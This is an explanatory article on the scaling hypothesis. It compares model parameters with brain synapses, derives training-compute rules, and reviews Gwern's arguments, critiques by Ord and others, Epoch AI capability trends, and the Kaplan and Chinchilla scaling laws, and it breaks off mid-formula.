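# The scaling hypothesis and the comparison of AI models with the human brain in parameters and compute

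## Parameters, synapses and compute: the basic quantities

The scaling hypothesis is the view that large artificial neural networks keep gaining general ability as developers give them more parameters, data and computing power, without any new principle of intelligence. A parameter, also called a weight, is a number inside a network that training adjusts. Neural networks are named after the brain and loosely modeled on it, so people who want to know how far scaling has to go often compare a model's parameters with the brain's synapses, the connections through which one neuron influences another.

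The human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, puts frontier models (the most capable at a given date) at roughly 5 trillion parameters in his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, but gives no source for the figure. If each parameter counts as one synapse, such a model has about a twentieth of the brain's connections, yet it can answer questions on more subjects than any person could. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in an interview reported by Fortune (2023) that OpenAI's GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any single human. Gwern's essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes the same point about even the weaker language models of 2024.

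Language models, however, learn from far more text than people do. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million words by adulthood. Developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and predicts, which are usually words or parts of words. That is at least 50,000 times as much text. Hinton guessed in 2023 that GPT-4 might have a "much better learning algorithm" than people have. The algorithm may be better at storing knowledge in few connections, but it looks far worse when judged by the amount of text it needs.

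### How a network computes and learns

An artificial neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer has nodes, each holding a number, and connections run from the nodes of one layer to those of the next. To find a node's value, the computer multiplies each incoming value by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed function to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. Without that last step, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. A layer that takes in three values and puts out two has 3 × 2 = 6 weights. Real layers take in and put out thousands of values, so one layer can have many millions of weights.

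A language model applies this machinery to text. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking rarer ones into pieces. The OpenAI study *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its tokenizer turned 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 tokens per word. The model looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, and passes these lists through its layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, a step called attention lets the calculation at each position use the tokens before it. The model then outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

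The loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. Kaplan and colleagues used the standard measure, cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a long stretch of text. A token given a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one given a probability of one tenth has a loss of 2.30. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8.

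Training starts with random weights and a large body of text. The model makes predictions for a batch of text, and the computer then works backwards through the layers to find how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, a method called backpropagation. It shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves to the next batch. Kaplan and colleagues normally repeated this 250,000 times, with about half a million tokens in each batch. The model picks up facts and rules of grammar only because weights that capture them predict text better. After training, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use.

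### What training and running cost

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. Training compute is a total, measured in FLOP, while the speed of a chip is a rate, measured in FLOP/s.

Two rules of thumb are enough for most estimates of the compute a model needs. N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens it is trained on.

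- Running the model costs about 2 × N FLOP per token.
- Training it costs about 6 × N × D FLOP in all.

The factor of 2 arises because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the factor of 6 from backpropagation. On the backward pass through a layer, the computer calculates how the loss depends on the layer's weights, in order to adjust them, and how it depends on the layer's inputs, in order to continue the calculation in the layer before. Each of these is a matrix multiplication as large as the forward one, so each takes another 2 × N operations per token. The backward pass therefore takes 4 × N operations per token, which brings the total to 6 × N.

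The first transformer, a small model that Google researchers built for translation in 2017, had 213 million parameters. They trained it for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens in all, counting repeats. The rule gives 6 × 213 million × 7.5 billion, or about 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A layer-by-layer count in *Estimation*, the documentation for the research institute Epoch AI's database of AI models, gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Most of the gap comes from the embeddings, about 62 million parameters that the computer looks up but doesn't multiply with. Without them, the rule gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸.

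Dividing the total by a chip's speed gives the training time. Nvidia's V100, a chip of that period, can do at most 125 trillion FLOP/s. Training runs never reach the maximum, and Epoch AI says they typically achieve 30–50% of it. At 30%, a single V100 would need about 52 hours to train the first transformer. Running the finished model takes roughly 3 × 10⁸ FLOP per token, which the same chip can do in about a hundred-thousandth of a second.

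The rules leave out the compute that attention uses to compare tokens with one another. These comparisons use no parameters, and the compute they need per token grows with the length of the text. For a large model that represents each token as a list of about 8,000 numbers, How To Scale Your Model calculates that they take more compute than the rest of training only when the text is longer than roughly 64,000 tokens.

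Both rules also assume a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has several blocks of weights, called "experts", where a dense model would have one. A small routing network sends each token to a few of the experts, typically two. Suppose a model has 1 billion parameters that every token uses and eight experts of 1 billion parameters each, two of which process any given token. It has 9 billion parameters in total but only 3 billion active parameters, meaning those it uses for one token. It therefore needs about 6 billion FLOP per token, while a dense model of the same total size would need 18 billion. In the 2N and 6ND rules, N has to be the number of active parameters.

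This complicates the comparison with the brain, even leaving biology aside. The total parameter count seems the better guide to how much a network can store, while the active count determines its compute. Patel does not say whether the 5 trillion figure refers to total or active parameters.

### Neurons and synapses

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other neurons and, when enough of them arrive close together, sends out an electrical pulse called a spike, which lasts about two milliseconds. The spike travels along a fibre to the cell's synapses. At most synapses, it releases a chemical that raises or lowers the voltage of the next neuron, and the size of this change is the strength of the synapse. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* gives an average of around 1,000 synapses per neuron, but few neurons are close to that average. The granule cells of the cerebellum, at the back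 of the brain, make up about half of all neurons and have only a few synapses each, while a Purkinje cell, in the same region, can have up to 200,000.

Neurons are quiet most of the time. The best guess in AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* is an average of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, based largely on the brain's energy use. Spikes take a lot of energy, and the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses only enough for about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. Scaling that up to the whole brain gives about 0.3, though AI Impacts is not very confident in the scaling method. Recordings from living human cortex also suggest low rates. A 2021 review, *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain*, gives 0.1 to 1.4 spikes per second as typical, though some studies report 4 to 7. Recordings probably overestimate the average, because electrodes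 tend to miss neurons that hardly ever fire.

Some neurons fire 500 times a second or more, according to *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* (2013). The time a neuron needs to recover after each spike limits its rate to a maximum of between 250 and 1,000 spikes per second. Estimating the brain's compute by multiplying synapses by spikes per second requires choosing an average firing rate, and even the best-guess range for that average spans a factor of twenty.

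Synapses also change with use, which neuroscientists call synaptic plasticity. In 1973 Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo reported that repeated bursts of stimulation lastingly strengthened synapses in the rabbit hippocampus, a region important for memory. This effect is called long-term potentiation. Abraham, Bliss and colleagues (2024) review the fifty years of work since then in *Long-term potentiation*. Researchers found that the strengthening can last at least a year in rats and that other patterns of stimulation weaken synapses.

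The most direct evidence that memories consist of changes in synapses, rather than just accompany them, comes from a 2014 experiment by Nabavi and colleagues. *Neural ensembles* (2024), a review, describes how the experimenters gave animals a foot shock together with pulses of light that activated the nerve fibres carrying sound signals to the amygdala, a region involved in fear. The animals came to fear the stimulation. When the experimenters applied a pattern of stimulation that weakens those synapses, the fear memory disappeared, and when they applied one that strengthens them, it came back. The review calls this the ultimate proof of a causal link. It also notes that learning changes how readily a neuron fires, so synaptic strengths may not account for everything a brain learns.

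Still, synapses resemble a network's weights in that both set how strongly one unit acts on another, and in both cases learning works largely by changing that strength. The brain also inspired artificial networks. Robert Wright, in a book excerpt in Fortune (2026), recalls interviewing Hinton in 1983, when Hinton was already arguing for machines "modeled loosely on the human brain". When Hinton and John Hopfield won a Nobel Prize for this line of work, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) explained that a network's connections "can be likened to synapses". A poster from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) adds that the differences between the two kinds of network are significant. Nobody has established how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse. The lecture notes *Computational Foundations* give a synapse count alongside a parameter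 count but note that it is unknown how far the two are comparable.

### Two meanings of "over-parameterised"

Gwern, among others, describes brains as over-parameterised. The word has two meanings, and they can give opposite verdicts on the same model.

In the classical sense, a model is over-parameterised if it has more parameters than training examples. A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can fit ten points exactly, including their measurement errors, and then miss an eleventh by a wide margin. Statisticians call this overfitting. Large neural networks often avoid it even when they have enough parameters to memorise their data, and why they do is one of the open questions in Gwern's earlier essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The term is also commonly used more loosely. The *‘NN sparsity’ directory*, an annotated reading list, calls networks over-parameterised because they have orders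 of magnitude more parameters than their tasks require.

The comparison with brains uses the other meaning, in which a model is over-parameterised if it has far more parameters than compute-optimal training would give a model with the same amount of data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so with fixed compute, doubling the parameters means halving the data. The compute-optimal split between the two is the one that gives the lowest loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find this split and concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb from their work as about 20 tokens per parameter.

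Gopher, a model that DeepMind described in 2021, was over-parameterised in one of the two senses but not the other. It had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. If each token counts as an example, Gopher had slightly fewer parameters than examples, so it was not over-parameterised in the classical sense. At 20 tokens per parameter, though, 300 billion tokens would suit a model of only 15 billion parameters, and Gopher was almost nineteen times that size. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by using the same amount of training compute on Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks.

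The 20-to-1 ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but developers often train a small model on far more text than the ratio suggests because a small model is cheaper to run. If a synapse can stand for a parameter and only language counts as data, the human brain is far from the ratio in the other direction. With 100 trillion synapses and 200 million words, a person would be over-parameterised in both senses.

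## What the scaling hypothesis claims

People compare synapses with parameters largely because they suspect that intelligence depends mostly on size. The essayist Gwern Branwen set out that view in *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, after OpenAI announced GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and much the same design. The gains from size had continued further than Gwern expected, and GPT-3 could do things nobody had designed it to do. Gwern concluded that intelligence may need nothing more than simple units and simple learning rules, applied to varied experience on a large enough scale.

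### Weak and strong forms

In Gwern's strong form of the hypothesis, once researchers have a network design that works at any size and for many kinds of data, they can simply train larger and larger networks. More sophisticated behaviour then appears because it is the easiest way for a network to do well on everything in its training, so nobody has to design separate parts for logic and planning. Gwern compares such a design with the brain, which on this view uses similar circuitry for very different jobs.

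The weak form, which Gwern attributed to the AI company DeepMind, holds that researchers would still have to find the right algorithm for each faculty, such as long-term memory or exploration, and assemble the parts into something like a mammal's brain. Each part would improve with size, and no special ingredient would separate a human-level system from a rat-level one. Gwern guessed that this route would take another decade or two.

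In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) use "weak" and "strong" for a different pair of claims. Their weak hypothesis is the technical claim that a model's loss on text it has not seen falls by about the same percentage with each doubling of training compute. Their strong hypothesis is the practical claim that the model gains new cognitive abilities as its loss falls. "Technical" and "practical" are clearer labels. Gwern's weak and strong forms are both mainly about the practical claim and differ over how much researchers still have to invent.

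The technical claim is easy to test, because it is false if the loss stops falling as developers add compute. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find it uninteresting on its own, because few people would care about lower loss if it brought no new abilities. They argue that the practical claim is not falsifiable as it stands. Its supporters do not say in advance which abilities will appear at which scale, so they can count any new ability as a success without ever having to count a missing one as a failure.

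Part of the difficulty lies in how researchers score the tests. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit sum right half the time will get the whole sum right about 3% of the time. If larger models get each digit right 90% of the time, they will get the whole sum right about 59% of the time. Accuracy per digit improves gradually, while the ability to add seems to appear suddenly. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite a 2023 study by Schaeffer and colleagues that found this pattern in GPT models. Apparently sudden gains in arithmetic became smooth once the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. This weakens the more dramatic claims about "emergent" abilities, but it also makes the practical claim easier to test, because forecasters can extrapolate a smooth curve.

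Gwern made at least one forecast of this kind. In 2020, judging by eye from the graphs, Gwern expected networks to master WinoGrande, a test of common sense, by 10 trillion parameters. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably ace it. The forecast could have failed, and it seems to have come true, although OpenAI has not published the size of either model. But Gwern's essay supports the philosophers' complaint about abilities in general, because Gwern answers the question of what future models would learn with "I don't know."

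### Why predicting text might require reasoning

The practical claim depends on the idea that a model that predicts text better should also think better. Gwern's reason for expecting this is that the easy ways to improve prediction run out. The essay tracks the improvement by measuring loss in bits per character, using base-2 logarithms. A model that gives equal probability to each of 256 possible characters has a loss of 8 bits per character. The figures below are Gwern's and are rough.

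| Loss in bits per character | What the model has picked up |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| About 5 | How common each letter is, and how often spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling, punctuation, plurals |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to occur near each other |
| About 2 | Sentences that mean something |
| 1 to 2 | Passages that sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | What people achieve when they guess the next character |

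The later steps look tiny by this measure. Take the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream." Readers would notice if a model chose between "he" and "she" at random, yet Gwern calculates that always getting the pronoun right would lower the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Having a character die and be alive again ten sentences later adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit to the loss. The remaining gap between a good model and a person therefore consists of rare mistakes, and avoiding them takes an understanding of cause and effect, of what people know and want, and of where an argument is going. Gwern argues that to predict every text as well as a person could, a model would have to understand what a person understands.

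A network can also lower its loss by memorising examples, but Gwern argues that this works only up to a point. A table of tens of thousands of worked sums may take up no more room in a network than a general procedure for addition, and it is quicker to learn, so the network memorises early in training. But a large body of text contains far more sums than any table can hold. After enough examples, the procedure can predict them all using less room than a table would need, so the network learns the procedure. A small network, or one trained on little data, never does, which would explain why some abilities appear only at scale.

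There is some direct evidence that prediction can produce this kind of structure. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite an experiment in which a network learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. The network formed an internal representation of the board, and its choice of moves depended on that representation. They caution that researchers have done little to show how such structure develops during training, so the idea that good prediction leads to a model of the world remains partly a conjecture.

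Gwern called the argument "logically impeccable" but found it too much like a magic trick to be convincing by itself. It describes a perfect or near-perfect predictor without showing how close anyone can get to one. There might not be enough text in the world, the networks might have to be impossibly large, or they might keep learning facts and turns of phrase without ever learning to reason. Gwern thought GPT-3 was the first good evidence that none of these problems would stop progress.

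### What GPT-3's few-shot results showed

OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token. In the best-known tests, the researchers used few-shot prompts, which contain some solved examples of a task, usually between 10 and 100, followed by an unsolved one. One-shot prompts contain a single example and zero-shot prompts contain none. GPT-3's weights stayed fixed, so it could learn from the examples only while processing the prompt. It could do some arithmetic, translate into English, unscramble anagrams and answer analogy questions from an American college entrance exam. More examples usually helped, and they helped large models more than small ones. Gwern took this as a sign of meta-learning, meaning that the network had learned how to learn by training on varied text. Nobody had built that ability into it, which is what the strong form of the hypothesis predicts.

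Gwern also wrote that GPT-3 had roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. But these figures are in different units, since GPT-2's is a base-2 logarithm and the formula behind GPT-3's uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was closer to a quarter. If anything, the correction strengthens Gwern's case, because a smaller fall in loss brought the same visible gain in ability.

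In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the blogger nostalgebraist accepts most of the enthusiasts' argument, agreeing that loss will keep falling as compute and data grow, perhaps until only the true randomness of text is left. Nostalgebraist also accepts that a model that reached that point would have a large share of all human abilities, but objects to the final step, that models get smarter fast enough along the way to matter. Scaling is a practical plan if a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times the compute, but not if it takes 10^100 times, even though the rest of the argument would still be true.

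In nost's view, the evidence from GPT-3 did not settle this. On most tasks GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had fine-tuned by adjusting its weights on examples of each task. Either few-shot prompting failed to bring out much of what GPT-3 could do, or a 500-fold increase in size had improved performance very little. The evidence for meta-learning was also doubtful. Nobody can learn French from a hundred pairs of sentences, so a model that translates French after seeing them must have known French already. Another blogger, janus, found that when GPT-3 failed at translation without examples, it often had not tried to translate. A clear enough instruction worked as well as a set of examples. Large models were getting better both at the tasks and at inferring which task the tester intended, and the published scores did not separate the two.

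Samples of GPT-3's writing gave nost the same impression. In one, a plot summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive in the hospital. Gwern expected a lower loss to remove this kind of error. In nost's experience, larger models went longer before making such errors, but the errors were just as senseless. From this, nost predicted that future models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not, and that their abstract reasoning would achieve little.

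That prediction has failed. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while mathematics is now one of the areas where models have improved fastest. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that AI has a growing role in mathematics publications. By the time nost published the draft, unfinished, in November 2021, its author no longer fully endorsed it. An added note mentions early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, in which some abilities rose sharply at around 100 billion parameters. The underlying doubt is harder to dismiss, because the models that became good at mathematics were not trained only on text prediction. Their success therefore does not show that lower loss alone would have been enough.

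### The Bitter Lesson

Supporters of scaling also appeal to the history of AI. In 2019 Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), published a short essay called "The Bitter Lesson". As Rushing and Gomez-Lavin summarise it, Sutton finds a recurring pattern in seventy years of research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, and it does well for a while. Then computers become faster, and a general method that can use the extra power overtakes it. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The general methods are search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning from data or experience.

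DeepMind's Go programs illustrate the scaling hypothesis well. Gwern points out that AlphaZero reached superhuman strength with a larger network and a richer training signal, and that the network could play at professional level even without search. Deep learning as a whole followed a similar course. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin note that its basic methods existed in the 1980s but became effective only in the 2010s, when researchers had larger datasets and could run the calculations on graphics chips.

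This history supports betting on methods that can use more compute, but it offers less support for the claim that today's methods are already sufficient. Chess programs first beat the world champion through fast search, which has little to do with large neural networks, and somebody still had to invent the transformer. Someone who holds Gwern's weak form of the hypothesis could accept all of Sutton's examples and still expect that several more inventions as important as the transformer will be needed before machines match people.

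### The scaled-up primate brain

Gwern's essay also argues briefly that powerful networks are just scaled-up weak ones, much as human brains look like scaled-up primate brains. The finding about brains comes from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, whose group found a way to count a brain's cells reliably. Neurons are packed much more densely in some regions than in others, so counts from thin slices can mislead. The group dissolved brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei and used a stain that marks neurons. They then counted the nuclei in small samples under a microscope and estimated the total from those counts. In 2009 they reported an average of about 86 billion neurons in four human brains, close to the number they would expect in a primate brain of that weight.

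The relation between brain weight and number of neurons differs among mammals. Rodent species with more neurons also tend to have larger ones, and Herculano-Houzel calculates that a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. In primates, neuron size changes little, and brain weight grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. According to the strong form of the scaling hypothesis, primates had a brain design that scales, and humans have the largest version of it.

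The neuron counts do not fully explain why humans are intelligent. They show that humans have no more neurons than expected for a primate brain of that weight, but not whether human neurons connect in the same pattern as a chimpanzee's or learn by the same rules. The total number of neurons also does not predict intelligence across species, evidently because it matters where the neurons are. The same method gives the African elephant about 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, and the elephant's cerebral cortex has only about a third as many neurons as the human one.

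A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, while GPT-3 was 117 times as large as GPT-2. If size alone separates people from chimpanzees, then tripling a brain does far more than tripling a language model has ever done. Alternatively, a modest increase in size may have made language and culture possible, and these may account for much of the remaining difference because they let each generation build on what earlier ones had worked out. Herculano-Houzel's finding weakens the objection that human intelligence needed a new kind of brain. However, the finding is compatible both with size being enough and with size being only one of several causes.

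### Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts that loss falls predictably but objects to the resources this requires. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, Ord reinterprets the graphs of Kaplan and colleagues, which supporters of scaling often show as evidence of steady progress. Both axes are logarithmic. On the graph for compute, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises by a factor of a million. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. The compute a model needs then grows as the 20th power of its accuracy, since 2²⁰ is about a million. The exponent is 11 for data and 13 for parameters. Computer scientists rarely see exponents above 3 in problems they consider tractable.

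The same pattern appears in finished models. By Ord's figures, GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. When OpenAI released o1, it published charts plotting the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition against compute on a logarithmic scale. The points rise in a fairly straight line, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by roughly the same factor.

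Ord also provides much of the reply. Developers spent very little at first, so they could afford to multiply their spending many times. Gwern estimated in 2020 that GPT-3 had cost about $5 million to train and that a model with trillions of parameters might cost $10 million to $100 million, which is little for a large company. The value of a model may also rise much faster than its accuracy. If a small improvement lets a model do a job that the previous one could not, that improvement is worth more than all the earlier ones.

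Gwern's pronoun example suggests why this might be so. Mastering "he" and "she" hardly changes the loss, so a small change in loss can accompany a large change in what a model can do. Ord's measure of accuracy also counts the unavoidable randomness of text as error. Suppose a model has a loss of 3, of which 2 is randomness that no model could predict. Lowering the loss to 2.5 would remove half of the avoidable error, but the model would be only a fifth more accurate by Ord's measure.

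Costs have also fallen. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Ord anticipated this reply, arguing that a better algorithm may cut the total cost to a third, but if the exponent stays the same, the next doubling of accuracy still costs a million times as much as the last. It remains unclear whether algorithmic improvements are greater at larger scales, because Ho and colleagues, who estimate how fast algorithms improve, did not have enough data to find out.

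The objection is to confidence in the strong form, not to the technical claim, which Ord assumes in his calculation. Even if more scale brings more intelligence, developers could run out of money, electricity, chips or text before their models are intelligent enough. Ord adds that human minds reach general intelligence without reading the whole internet, so a far more efficient way of learning must exist.

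### How the hypothesis has fared

To find out whether ability has kept growing, researchers need a measure that works across several generations of models. Single benchmarks are poor at this because models soon get nearly everything right. Ho and colleagues solved the problem by fitting one formula to 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise as capability grows. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. This method can place models that never took the same test on one scale, as long as other models link their tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses it and fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

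The scale makes it possible to check the practical claim. In 2023 Meta released LLaMA in four sizes, all built in much the same way. The models have 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, and they score 96, 100, 107 and 110 in Epoch AI's data. Ho and colleagues found that within each of three Llama generations, capability rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. On average, ten times the compute added about 0.39 units on their original scale, or about two thirds of the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Each generation has only four models, but this is the clearest evidence here that scaling up by itself brings broader ability.

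Frontier models have improved faster than believers in pure text prediction could reasonably have expected. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the best ordinary models gained about 6 points a year on the index. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the best models have since gained about 14 points a year, from 137 for o1-mini to 162 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, a later analysis by Lee, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166. Epoch AI recalculates the scores from time to time, so figures from different analyses can differ by a point or two.

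Epoch AI is less sure about when and why progress sped up. Its earlier analysis dated the change to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, with the rate rising from about 8 to 15 points a year. That analysis fitted two straight lines that had to meet. The newer one allows a gap between them, and in September 2024 the line for reasoning models starts nearly 5 points above the other. If the lines had to meet, a jump of that size would move their meeting point earlier, which may fully explain the earlier date.

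The speed-up is also clearer in some areas than in others. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four measures of progress. Three sped up when reasoning models arrived, but they rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked automatically and which are therefore well suited to reinforcement learning. The fourth uses unusual machine-learning problems and allows only five attempts at each, with no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though it includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

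### Do better algorithms count for the hypothesis or against it?

Reasoning models can look like evidence against the strong form, because progress sped up when developers changed the method, and the new method can improve a model a great deal without adding any parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base network as V3, which it had released less than a month earlier. V3 scores 133 on the index and R1 nearly 140. At the rate ordinary models were improving, that gain would have taken about a year.

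But the new method is also simple and general. Developers reward a model for correct answers, and it develops useful habits of reasoning in training, as R1 did without anyone writing rules of logic into it. The results also improve with compute. OpenAI's charts for o1 show this for both the compute used in training and the compute used in answering. Reasoning models can therefore be seen as another case of Sutton's lesson, and they gave developers a second place to use compute when the first was getting expensive.

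The same ambiguity applies to algorithmic progress in general. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability has fallen about sixfold a year. The best models gained 0.55 units a year on their capability scale, and about 0.3 of that would have come without any increase in compute. The remaining 0.25 corresponds to a 4.5-fold yearly increase in training compute, close to the fourfold growth that Ord cites from Epoch AI. On these central figures, better methods account for slightly more than half of all progress. However, estimates of the yearly saving range from none to fiftyfold, because estimates of how much extra compute improves capability differ widely across the three generations of Llama models.

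They also use "algorithms" loosely, to cover everything that training compute does not explain, including better data and the extra compute that reasoning models use to answer. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scores 116, above the 110 of the 65-billion-parameter model from a year earlier, although the margins of error overlap. Meta trained the smaller model on about ten times as much text, so the total compute was similar. Using more text counts as scaling, since the hypothesis has always included increasing data, but choosing better text, or writing thousands of mathematics problems with checkable answers, takes human judgement about what a model should learn.

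Progress in algorithms fits the strong form well if better methods only reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability, because they then have the same effect as adding compute. If some abilities were out of reach for the old methods at any size, then researchers have been adding something that scale could not provide, as the weak form says they must. Gwern expected better methods to save compute. In the 2020 essay, he calls GPT-3's design obsolete and says that even the older recurrent networks would probably have worked with more compute. The estimates of Ho and colleagues cannot settle the question, because their formula treats every improvement in method as a saving in compute. The direct test would be to train a model with old methods and enough extra compute to make up the difference. At a sixfold saving per year, matching a new model with methods from three years earlier would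 take about 216 times its training compute, and no developer has a reason to do that.

The unevenness of recent progress is easier to study. The strong form of the hypothesis predicts general ability, so training on mathematics and code should improve other abilities too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Some of that gap may close as models improve. If it persists while mathematics scores keep rising, that would suggest developers mostly get the abilities they train for, and that scaling extends those abilities to other tasks less than Gwern hoped.

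## How loss depends on parameters, data and compute

The claim that loss falls predictably as models grow is the best-tested part of the scaling hypothesis. Researchers train hundreds of fairly small models, fit a formula to their losses, and check whether it predicts the loss of a much larger one. They also use these formulas, called scaling laws, to work out how best to divide training compute between parameters and data. The same formulas can therefore be used to judge whether a model, or a brain, is too large for the data it learns from.

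### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that loss follows a power law in the number of parameters, in the amount of data and in training compute. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For example, each doubling of the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%, provided the model had enough data and training. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The depth and width of the network made little difference.

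Larger models also learned more from each token. Kaplan and colleagues therefore advised developers to train very large models on fairly little text, and to stop well before the loss levelled off. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely took this advice. GPT-3 and the much larger Gopher were each trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, was trained on 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter.

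Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues concluded instead that, as compute increases, parameters and data should grow at almost exactly the same rate. They trained models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one analysis, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In another, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size of the model within each. For each budget, loss fell as models got larger and then rose again, so the lowest point gave the best size. Both analyses led to the same conclusion. With a thousand times the compute, a developer should use about 32 times as many parameters and 32 times as much text, whereas the earlier advice would give 166 times the parameters and 6 times the text.

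Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it gradually, and the final loss is lowest when the decline lasts about as long as the training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, so losses measured early in a run, when the learning rate was still high, made short training look worse than it was. The effect was strongest at small budgets, where the best runs are short, so small models trained for longer looked best there. The effect faded as budgets grew, so the best model size seemed to rise faster with budget than it does.

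The models in the earlier study were also small, many with fewer than 100 million parameters, and Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of the count. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) mentions this way of counting in its review of attempts to reconcile the two results. Leaving embeddings out matters because they make up a larger share of the parameters in small models. Suppose one model has 100 million parameters, 40 million of them embeddings, and another has 1 billion, 100 million of them embeddings. The second is ten times as large by the full count but fifteen times as large without embeddings. The 2025 study also varied the Chinchilla analysis in several ways, and the results still supported scaling parameters and data together.

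### The formula and the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted one formula to all their results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that the researchers chose to fit the data. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly random. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The exponents α and β set how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow. The original fit gave E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849.

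The best split of a budget follows from the formula. Let C be the training compute. Since C = 6ND, a developer who chooses N has also chosen D, which must equal C/(6N). Putting this into the formula leaves the loss depending on N alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

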